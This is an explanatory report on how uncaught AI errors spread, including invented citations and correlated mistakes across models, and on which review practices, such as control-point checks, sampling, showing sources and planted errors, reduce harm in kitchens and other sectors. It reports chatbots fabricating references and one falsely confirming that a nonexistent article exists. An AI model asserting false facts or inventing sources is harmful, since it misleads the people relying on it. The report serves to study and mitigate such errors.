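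The false reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar when a librarian examined it. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no work in its index, it may create an entry for the missing work, with a title and a citation count but no text. These entries are useful for real books that exist only in print. But a researcher who sees an entry with dozens of citations may assume that the work is real and cite it too, which adds to the count.

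Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it replied that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page for a different article, which cited the false reference. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as false because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors said so, but its answers varied with the wording of the prompt.

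Another study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, analysed 137 papers in connection with the same reference. It found that the false citations combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, and that nearly 30% were duplicates. If every writer had copied the reference from an earlier paper, more of the citations would probably be identical, so chatbots may have produced similar references repeatedly.

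The same study had AI write ten essays on the topic. Of the references in those essays, 9.2% were invented, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the false article. A citation count therefore can't show how far an error has spread, because some of the citing papers may have got it straight from a chatbot.

AI may not have started this error. Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although they came from such poor sources that the dates may be wrong. People were already copying references to papers they hadn't read. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

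*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked for untraceable references in papers published at four major conferences. It found at least one in every 2025 collection it examined, and in some, up to 6% of papers had them. It can't prove that any particular one came from AI. It warns that such references may enter the databases that other authors trust.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their audit could miss some of the most cited invented references, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title. An invented article with 43 citations might pass that test.

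### Why many users share a mistake

The 137 papers suggest that an error can also reach many people without anyone copying it. If a model tends to leave shrimp out of the allergens in green curry, unconnected canteens that use it can all end up with the same wrong menu. Such correlated errors can also occur across different models, because developers train them on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The data were the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another.

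On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

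Better models may agree more because they have stopped making careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, because several good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but a more recent test found even closer agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

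Shared judgements can matter most to someone who applies to many organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. But an applicant whom one model misjudged would have been less likely to get a fairer assessment from another employer.

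### Asking a second model

A canteen manager who doubts a menu might ask another chatbot the same questions and look for differences. Suppose the first chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, and the second is also wrong on 40 of those questions. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the first leaderboard, they will agree on 24 of the 100 errors, and the manager won't notice those. If the second chatbot were wrong on only 10% of the questions, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, they would agree on about 3 of the 100 errors.

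The comparison would still reveal 76 of the errors, which is far better than not checking. But the manager would then have to work out which chatbot was right, and in 16 of the 76 cases both would be wrong.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%. A manager wouldn't know in advance which model was best, so a vote might still be better than picking one at random.

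Agreement between models is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but an invented reference could have any of countless titles, so two models are less likely to invent the same one by chance. Allergen marks are closer to multiple choice because each allergen is either marked or not, so two chatbots that both miss the shrimp will produce identical marks.

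Accounts from students show both outcomes. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software engineering students who used AI in a semester-long team project. One student, asked how they checked AI answers when they were stuck, said they had tried a different model because time was short, but it "kept giving similar answers". Another had spent a long time on a database problem while one model suggested several fixes that didn't work, but a second model found the cause immediately.

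These are two people's recollections, so they don't show how often switching helps. Models can also give similar answers because the user gave them the same information. The student whose second model didn't help also described a software problem in which the team couldn't give the AI all the relevant information. If the canteen manager doesn't say which brand of curry paste the kitchen uses, no chatbot can determine whether the paste contains shrimp, however it was trained.

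### How the habit of not checking spreads

People can also learn from each other not to check. A new kitchen assistant who sees everyone cook straight from the chatbot's cards may conclude that there is no need to read the labels. In the reuse calculation, writers would then catch a smaller share of errors, and an error that would once have died out could keep spreading.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who each did 100 tasks. For each task, a person could work alone, accept an AI answer without checking it, or verify it. They tended to choose the option they expected to give the best result for the least effort. Those who verified an answer learned how good it was, while those who accepted it got a vaguer and more optimistic impression.

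The simulation then connected people to neighbours. When they learned only from how their neighbours' AI answers turned out, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but average overreliance hardly changed. Biswas measured overreliance by scoring each unchecked answer 1 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was right, then averaging over everyone's choices. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, overreliance was about 0.30.

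Biswas next made accepting an answer unchecked more attractive when neighbours did it too. The simulation added s × π to its value, where π is the share of neighbours who had just done so and s is the strength of their influence. At s = 0.6, for instance, seeing half of the neighbours do so adds 0.3, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Overreliance then rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tasks on which people verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.4%, although neither the AI system nor the people were any worse than before.

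Several changes at least partly reversed the effect. Biswas tested them at s = 0.3, where overreliance was 0.49 and people verified 4% of answers. When people could also see their neighbours verifying and found that attractive, everyone ended up verifying and overreliance fell to zero. Reducing the influence of unchecked use by 40% lowered overreliance to 0.39 and raised verification to 17%. Reducing the burden of verification to a quarter of its original level raised verification only to 12%.

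The first of these results is too optimistic, because Biswas gave neighbours who verified more than three times as much influence as neighbours who didn't. When verifiers had less influence, the recovery was only partial. In a real kitchen, a cook who reads a label may also be harder to notice than one who starts cooking at once.

The numbers come from a simulation, not real workplaces, and Biswas presents the results as hypotheses to test. The simulation, for example, kept the AI's quality and the network of neighbours fixed, whereas a real team might become more careful after an incident. A company could test the main idea by showing some teams how often their colleagues check AI output, then comparing how often each team checks it.

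### What stops a chain

Physical limits stop some errors. If a storeroom has space for 200 kilograms of rice, a delivery of 600 won't fit, no matter who approved the order. But such limits often work only after someone has spent the money, as when Andon Café received eggs it had no stove to cook. They also don't stop errors in information, such as a wrong potassium figure on a menu or a false reference.

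Complaints stop other errors, if the person who notices the error can reach someone able to correct it. A diner who tells the server that the soup is too salty may improve that day's soup without changing the recipe card that 40 kitchens use. Williamson and Piattoeva couldn't withdraw an article they had never written, because it existed only in other people's reference lists. Their public denial helped somewhat, because the paid version of ChatGPT could find it.

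Hidden errors more often come to light through reconciliation, which means comparing two records that should match. A canteen can compare its stock records with what is on the shelves, as Starbucks staff could with the app's counts. The more often it does this, the less an error can grow. If a wrong recipe leads the canteen to order 5 kilograms too much rice every working day, a weekly count will reveal the surplus by the time it reaches 25 kilograms, while a monthly count could let it grow to about 105.

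The two records must come from different sources. If the storekeeper fills in the stock record by copying the order form, the two will match even if half the rice never arrived. Tay had a similar problem with the free version of ChatGPT, because the web page that seemed to confirm the article was only repeating the false reference.

Academic databases can automatically match references against their records. Tay writes that two large research indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that match a work they already hold, so an invented article doesn't get its own entry. Loose matching can still attach the false reference to a real article with a similar title. Some research tools go further and let the language model cite sources only by ID number. Ordinary software then checks that the number belongs to a document the tool has retrieved, and fills in the title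 and authors.

This prevents invented titles but not false descriptions of real works, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and much harder to detect because someone has to read the source. They also point out that there is no index for looking up each factual claim in a government report or clinical note.

Finding an error doesn't remove its copies. If the catering company corrects the green curry card in its shared folder, the 40 kitchens will still have the old printed cards. Head office can replace them quickly if it has kept a list of who received the card. Without a list, it has to ask every kitchen, and any kitchen that passed the card on may have to ask the people it gave it to.

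## Which review practices reduce harm

Correcting a recipe card before anyone prints it takes much less work than recalling it from 40 kitchens. Several review practices could catch an error that early, but they suit different mistakes, and some take nearly as much time as the AI saves. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments. Others have a long record in food safety or aviation, but nobody seems to have run a controlled test of them on AI output.

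### Critical control points on an AI-written menu

Food businesses use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) to decide what to check. The food company Pillsbury developed this method with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s for astronauts' meals. Testing enough finished meals to be confident about a batch would have used up most of it, so Pillsbury looked for the steps at which food could become dangerous and controlled those steps every time.

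Kitchen staff first list what could make a diner ill. For each hazard, they find a step at which they can still prevent the harm and set a limit, such as 70°C for two minutes in the middle of the chicken. They measure against the limit every time, follow an agreed correction if the food fails, and record the result. Someone also periodically confirms that the thermometer is accurate and that staff really do the checks they record.

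For an AI-written menu, the manager would look for the lines that could hurt someone before anybody notices a mistake.

| Part of the menu | What staff compare it with | Limit | What they do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergen marks | Labels on the ingredients in the kitchen | Every allergen on a label has a mark on the menu | Correct the menu or drop the dish |
| Cooking times | A thermometer in the food | 70°C for two minutes | Cook the food longer |
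| Figures for special diets | A dietitian's calculation | The diner's prescribed limit | Replace the dish |
| Seasoning and order of dishes | The cook's own taste | None | Adjust as the cook sees fit |

These checks work even if no one notices anything odd in the chatbot's text. The thermometer gives the same reading whether the cooking time on the card is eight minutes or eighteen, so a cook who trusts the card will still find out that the chicken is raw. Likewise, a cook who doesn't suspect a problem with the green curry will find the shrimp by comparing the label with the menu.

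The timing of each check also matters. If the cook reads the labels on Monday and the supplier sends a different curry paste on Wednesday, Monday's check doesn't cover Thursday's lunch. Staff should compare the label with the menu when they open the tub. The potassium check has to happen earlier, while there is still time to order ingredients for another dish.

Checking potassium is also the most expensive item in the table. A canteen could reduce the cost by having a dietitian calculate the potassium in 20 dishes once and letting the chatbot choose only from those dishes when a diner has kidney disease.

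HACCP covers only the hazards that somebody thought to list. Few kitchens would list sodium bromide, although a rule that every ingredient must come from a food supplier would have kept it out. Similarly, a consultancy could leave the wording of a report to its author but require someone to open every cited source before the report goes out.

### Sampling

A manager who can't check every card might check a random sample. If a share r of the cards contains a certain error, the chance that a sample of n cards includes it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A sample of 30 cards has about a 71% chance of including an error present in 4% of cards, but only about a 1% chance of including one present in 0.04%. A 95% chance of including the rarer error would require a sample of about 7,500 cards, which is more than 37 seasons' worth for a canteen that uses 200 new cards a season.

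These figures assume that the manager recognises every error. If the manager recognises only 70% of them, the chance of finding the common error falls from 71% to 57%.

Sampling is more useful for noticing that a chatbot has got worse. Suppose the manager checks 30 cards after every model update and stops using the chatbot if four or more are wrong. The manager would stop using it about 3% of the time if the error rate is still 4%, and about 88% of the time if the update has raised the rate to 20%.

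But a sample does little to protect diners directly. Checking 30 of 200 cards leaves 85% of the errors in place on average, even if the manager catches every error in the sample. Sampling can therefore be used to monitor wrong quantities, but staff still have to check the allergen marks on every card.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs, known as cognitive forcing, make people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first,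 which they could then revise.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who used one of the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got these meals right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

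Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). People who used the forcing designs must therefore have lost some of the benefit of correct suggestions. The three designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Other results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the tasks. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both and some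 neither.

People who answered questions about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered what-if questions, but no group did reliably better than people who got no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions, which contradicts the raw figures. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although people who answered them missed the most errors. A company that chooses a review method based on what its staff prefer might therefore choose a worse one.

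Deciding first can also take too long. A manager who has to write a whole menu before seeing the chatbot's version saves no time by using the chatbot. The canteen could limit the practice to allergens by having the cook list them from the labels before looking at the chatbot's marks on the menu. This takes little longer than reading the labels, and it keeps the marks from influencing what the cook notices.

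### Showing the sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with an AI's answer in front of them. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
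|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Adding sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers, while adding an explanation made them agree more often whether or not the answer was right.

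Participants opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers, so reading the sources may not explain all of the benefit. Some wrote that they trusted an answer more just because it had links. The links in this experiment led to real and generally accurate pages, but a chatbot that invents references could gain the same trust.

People look at evidence more often when it is on the same screen. Warren and colleagues had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents they could open beside each verdict. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants still chose to use the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, and 73% of the time when it was right. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence helped.

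Written explanations didn't reliably change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they may have led people to read less. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. A canteen that wants its cook to look at the ingredients should therefore print the ingredient list from the label beside the allergen marks and leave out the chatbot's reasons.

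### Evidence before the answer in VArify

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried showing the evidence first in *VArify*, a program that helps food scientists check AI answers about foods, chemicals and diseases against a database drawn from more than 155,000 papers. They began with five graduate students, who used an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence. The researchers planted errors in the system, such as reversing a positive or negative link between a chemical and a disease. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for something that matched it. One skipped checking whenever an answer fitted their expectations.

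VArify therefore shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm they have reviewed it. Six food science researchers tried the program, this time without planted errors. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that experimenters had injected the curcumin. The same person noticed that the program had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of heart disease, and corrected the search. But another participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

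Lee and colleagues say that their study doesn't establish that VArify improves checking. They had no comparison group, and because they didn't plant errors, they couldn't count how many mistakes people missed. An AI model also writes the summary of the evidence, so the summary can leave things out. If a fact is missing from the evidence and the user doesn't know it, nothing on the screen will show that it's missing. For example, a cook who doesn't know that curry paste can contain shrimp would still need to check the label.

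### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

A general warning takes almost no effort to add, but it usually does little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard notice in a randomised trial. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Their review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies organisations could easily adopt.

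*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a better result for a reminder to verify the advice. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. The figures below cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
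|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With the model's uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The other two changes seem mostly to have made people less willing to follow any advice. None of the three significantly improved final accuracy. In a second task, estimating the number of objects in pictures, none improved the balance either. The researchers also caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day, which a nine-minute experiment can't test.

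Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people found more errors after reading about where an AI system tends to fail. A canteen could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "this chatbot's potassium figures are often too low", so the cook knows what to check. The canteen would need an audit to identify this pattern.

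Longer training has not yet had a fair test. All the physicians in the trial that NEJM Clinician describes had taken an AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

### Planted errors

Airports use planted errors to keep X-ray screeners alert. Software adds the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback even though real weapons are rare. In a laboratory study that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people searching cluttered pictures missed 30% of targets when only 1% of the pictures contained one, compared with 7% when half did.

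A canteen manager could estimate what share of errors the cook catches by removing an allergen mark from a few cards and counting how many the cook sends back. If the cook finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 70%, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The manager has to keep a list of the altered cards and take back any that the cook misses before anyone uses them.

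Planted errors should resemble real ones. A cook who practices only on absurd quantities of rice may get better at spotting those without checking labels any more often. It is also unclear whether the benefit would last for months in a kitchen or office, because airport screeners examine images all day, while a cook reads cards between other jobs.

### Review by a second person

Suppose 5% of recipe cards are wrong and one careful reader finds half of the errors, leaving 2.5% of cards wrong. A second, equally careful reader working independently would halve that to 1.25%. But each reader may relax because someone else will also look. If each finds only 30% of the errors, 2.45% of cards are still wrong, which is hardly better than with one careful reader and takes twice the staff time. If each finds only 25%, the result is worse than with one.

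Approval can easily become a formality if a person can give it without checking anything, as with the West Midlands Police report. A tick box like VArify's has the same weakness.

The canteen can instead ask for something a person can produce only by checking. For example, a second person could write down the allergens from the labels without seeing the first person's list. If the two lists differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the manager knows which label to recheck. The method works better if the two people know different things. A storekeeper may know that the supplier changed the curry paste this week, while the cook knows which paste goes into which dish.

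This doubles the time spent on labels, so a canteen would probably reserve it for diners with severe allergies. If two people had to approve the whole menu, they would take longer and might find fewer of the dangerous errors.

### Review by a second AI

Having a second chatbot check the cards costs much less than having a second person do it, but its approval is weaker evidence that a card is correct because models often make the same errors. It may be more useful for choosing which cards a person should read.

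Suppose 10 of 200 cards are wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 6 of the wrong cards and, by mistake, 19 of the right ones. If the cook reads only the 25 flagged cards and recognises half of the errors, this removes 3 wrong cards, whereas reading all 200 would have removed 5. That may be a good trade for wrong quantities of rice, but it is a bad one for allergens, since staff may assume that the 4 wrong cards the reviewer didn't flag are safe.

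A second AI can catch more errors if it gets information that the first one lacked. For example, it might find shrimp listed in a photograph of a curry paste label that it would have missed by rereading a menu. It could also misread the label, so a person should still check the allergens.

### Comparing the practices

| Practice | Errors it suits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks at control points | Known serious hazards, including hidden errors | Little for labels and temperatures, much more for nutrients | Long use in food safety, but no known trial on AI menus |
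| Random samples | Common errors and sudden changes | Reading about 30 cards at a time | The probabilities are certain if the sample is random |
| Deciding first | Errors in subjects the reviewer knows | Working out an answer | Several experiments with mixed results |
| Sources beside the answer | Claims that a reliable source covers | Providing the sources and reading them | Experiments suggest a moderate benefit |
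| General warnings | No particular kind | Almost nothing | Mostly weak or mixed results |
| Planted errors | Errors like the planted ones | Preparing and retrieving the cards | Use in airports and related laboratory work |
| A second person | Errors outside the first person's knowledge | Up to twice the staff time | Depends heavily on independence |
| A second AI | Errors that the two models don't share | Following up false alarms | Studies of shared errors, but few tests in ordinary workplaces |

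For a canteen, the label and thermometer checks are the best place to start, though no experiment has tested them on AI menus. They are inexpensive, and they work even when nobody suspects the chatbot is wrong. In the experiments, people mostly judged answers on a screen, and even with the better remedies they accepted many wrong ones.

### Who must check and who pays

Food businesses in Britain and the EU must give customers accurate information about 14 allergens and base their safety procedures on HACCP, even if a chatbot wrote the menu. In Britain, a business can defend itself against some charges under food law by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Records of label checks would support that defence much better than a chatbot's menu that nobody had checked against the ingredients.

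The EU's AI Act adds few duties for using AI to write menus and memos, because such uses normally count as minimal risk. Blanchard and colleagues point to Article 50, which requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires organisations to disclose AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives a newspaper a small reason to have a person review an AI-written article, but the disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to check the potassium figures on a canteen menu.

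The EU's new Product Liability Directive could change who pays for injuries. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. As adopted in 2024, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of surplus rice or a useless report.

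It is less clear whether a wrong recipe would count as a defect in the chatbot, because the directive's preamble says information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court ruled the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's developer might make a similar argument, although software that generates advice differs from a printed page.

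Greater liability can also make a check worthwhile for the person who decides whether to do it. In the earlier invented example, a £1 label check saved the canteen manager only £0.90. If the manager expected to bear a tenth of the loss from an allergic reaction instead of a twentieth, the same check would save them £1.80.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. It held the airline responsible even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the website, and saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to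 believe.

The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Few customers would go to a tribunal over that amount, so a company that considers only the cost of claims might find it cheaper not to check its chatbot's answers.

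## Which sectors are most exposed

Review takes staff time, so it matters most in the sectors where uncaught AI errors would do the most harm. A sector's exposure to that harm depends on five questions:

- How much does the sector use AI?
- How often does the output go unchecked?
- Are the errors visible or hidden?
- How bad is the worst error that could happen, even if it is rare?
- How many people does one output reach?

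Official statistics answer only the first question. The other answers have to come from audits, surveys and reported cases, or from judgement.

### AI use by industry

The US government surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, as of 3 May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes publishers and software companies, were using AI. The figure was 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% across all businesses.

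Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which run to 1 November 2026, put AI use in health care and social assistance at 25.3%, almost the same as the 25.0% for all businesses. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, lists education and professional services (which include law firms and consultancies) among the leading sectors. The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, so it has no figure for police forces or ministries, and its education figure probably leaves out state schools.

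The Census Bureau has twice changed its survey question about businesses' use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about AI used "in any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that about 12% of businesses with 250 or more employees reported using AI in September 2025, and around 30% did by February 2026. Much of that rise probably came from the new wording, so the older and newer figures aren't directly comparable.

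The second change came on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The rate for all businesses barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%. The health care rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had moved by about three points between earlier surveys, so the fall may be chance.

In the European Union, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from the statistics office Eurostat. The share was more than 60% in information and communication and 40% in professional and scientific services, but generally below 12% in accommodation and food. Eurostat leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones. They may also be out of date, because Statistics Finland's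 *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year.

All these surveys count businesses rather than outputs, so a shop that asks a chatbot for one slogan counts the same as a publisher that uses AI for every article. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when each business is weighted by its number of employees. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied. Other measures differ even more. The highest in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is from a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly.

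### What restaurants use AI for

The National Restaurant Association's *State of the Restaurant Industry 2026* found that 26% of US restaurant operators use tools that include AI. Press accounts often repeat this figure without the breakdown. For example, IBTimes Australia's *AI-Generated Food Images Spoil Appetites As Restaurants Turn To ChatGPT* says that 26% use AI for marketing, stock, scheduling, menus or orders, which could suggest that a quarter of restaurants have AI-written menus.

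The figures for individual tasks are much lower. Marketing is the most common, at 17% of operators, followed by administration at 10%. Only 7% use AI for "menu optimization", 7% for staff scheduling, 6% for managing stock and 6% for taking orders. The menu figure may overstate how many restaurants have AI write menus, since optimising a menu can also mean setting prices or choosing which dishes to promote. But the figures may also miss some use, since operators may not know that a cook has asked a chatbot for a recipe.

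Marketing errors are mostly easy to see and cost little. *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes AI-generated pictures of sandwiches with rows of identical holes and repeated ingredients, which customers noticed at once. The owners of one San Francisco café took down their AI-generated signs and spent about $700 painting over graffiti that mocked them. A picture can still mislead customers by showing more meat than the sandwich contains, but they will see the difference when the food arrives.

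Stock tools have a different weakness, which is their reliance on accurate stock records. Restaurants enter much of their data by hand, so it always contains some mistakes, as the James Beard Foundation's *10 things you need to know about restaurant tech and AI* points out. If a storekeeper records 20 cartons of cream as 2, an AI system can calculate the next order correctly from that figure and still order too much. Checking the calculation would not reveal the mistake, so someone would have to count the cartons in the fridge.

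### Exposure by sector

The table lists the sectors from most to least exposed. An asterisk marks a rating that rests mainly on judgement. The overall ratings are all judgements too, based mainly on whether a serious error could reach someone unnoticed, then on how much the sector uses AI and how many people one output reaches.

| Sector | AI use | Unchecked output | Hidden errors | Worst rare error | Reach of one output | Overall |
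|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health administration | Medium | Medium* | High | High | Low* | High |
| Public administration | Medium* | Medium* | High | High* | High* | High |
| Law and consulting | High | Medium* | High | High | Low* | Medium |
| Education | High | High* | High* | Medium* | Medium* | Medium |
| Food service | Low | High* | Medium | High | Medium* | Medium |
| Media | High | Medium* | Medium | Medium* | High | Medium |
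| Software | High | Low | Medium* | High* | High* | Medium |
| Retail and stock control | Low | Medium* | Low | Low* | Medium | Low |

The column on unchecked output has the weakest evidence. The adoption surveys count businesses that use AI, not outputs that somebody checks, and only the software rating is based on records of reviews. Gillespie and colleagues also found no difference in careless use between industries once they accounted for how often people used AI, so sectors may differ less than the ratings in this column suggest.

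**Health administration** covers clerical work such as appointment letters, summaries of notes and diet sheets, but not diagnosis. It ranks first because its errors can be hidden and dangerous. In the audit of meal plans for haemodialysis patients, most of the potassium totals were wrong, yet nearly all the totals from three of the four chatbots looked safe. Most of these documents affect only one patient, which lowers the rating for reach. According to Kent Applied, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other ambulatory care. Since staff in these facilities prepare most of what residents eat, the lower use limits the risk there for now.

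The ratings for **public administration** are based on less evidence. Its level of AI use is a guess because the Census survey leaves out public bodies. The West Midlands Police report shows that an invented fact can pass through several levels of approval, and one official document may affect thousands of people. Public administration ranks below health administration because people can often appeal against an official decision, whereas errors in health administration can cause irreversible harm, such as a heart attack.

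In **law and consulting**, an invented citation looks like a real one, and a client can lose a case because of it. Opposing lawyers have reason to look for such mistakes, and some courts require lawyers to verify their citations. Consultants have no opponent checking their work, and their clients may file a report without checking it either, so consulting might rank as more exposed than law if the two were ranked separately.

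**Education** has high AI use, and the people reading the output are often the least able to judge it. A pupil learning about photosynthesis for the first time can't tell that an AI-written worksheet has it backwards. The rating for unchecked output draws on the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which students were more likely than employees to have relied on AI without evaluating the result. The survey covered students but not teachers, so the rating keeps its asterisk. Most mistakes in lessons can be corrected later, though a wrong exam mark or a false accusation of cheating could do lasting damage.

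**Food service** would rank higher if more kitchens used AI for menus. The worst errors can cause fatal allergic reactions, and the person who cooks the dish may never check the menu against the ingredient label. But wrong quantities and missing steps usually show up during cooking, so the sector gets a medium rating for hidden errors. A restaurant that already uses a chatbot to mark allergens is about as exposed as a hospital office, regardless of the sector's average.

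**Media** organisations reach many people with one article, so a mistake spreads widely, but many readers might also notice it. Readers noticed the invented novels in the summer reading list within days. A foraging guide that confuses two mushrooms could kill someone, while a false date in a film review does little harm, so an editor should treat the guide more like a diet sheet than a review.

**Retail** ranks last because stock errors tend to be noticed. Staff can compare a count with the shelf, as they could at Starbucks, and the usual result of an error is an empty shelf or a surplus. Retailers also seem to make little use of AI for stock. Bonney and colleagues report that US businesses that use AI are least likely to use it for distribution, production and sourcing, while 52% use it for sales and marketing. The low rating doesn't cover every retail task. AI-written allergen information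 on a supermarket's website, for example, belongs with food service.

Neighbouring sectors in the table could easily swap places. The evidence supports the top and bottom of the ranking better than the order in the middle.

### High use with low exposure

Epoch AI found that 57% of workers who design computer systems or software use AI for that task, the highest share of the ten tasks in its poll. Yet software ranks near the bottom of the table, because a company can run a program before releasing it. Many companies also write automated tests, which run the program on known cases and compare the results with the right answers, so a programmer who breaks the sales tax calculation may learn about it within minutes.

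A diet plan has no such test. The patient can cook every meal on it without anyone measuring the potassium.

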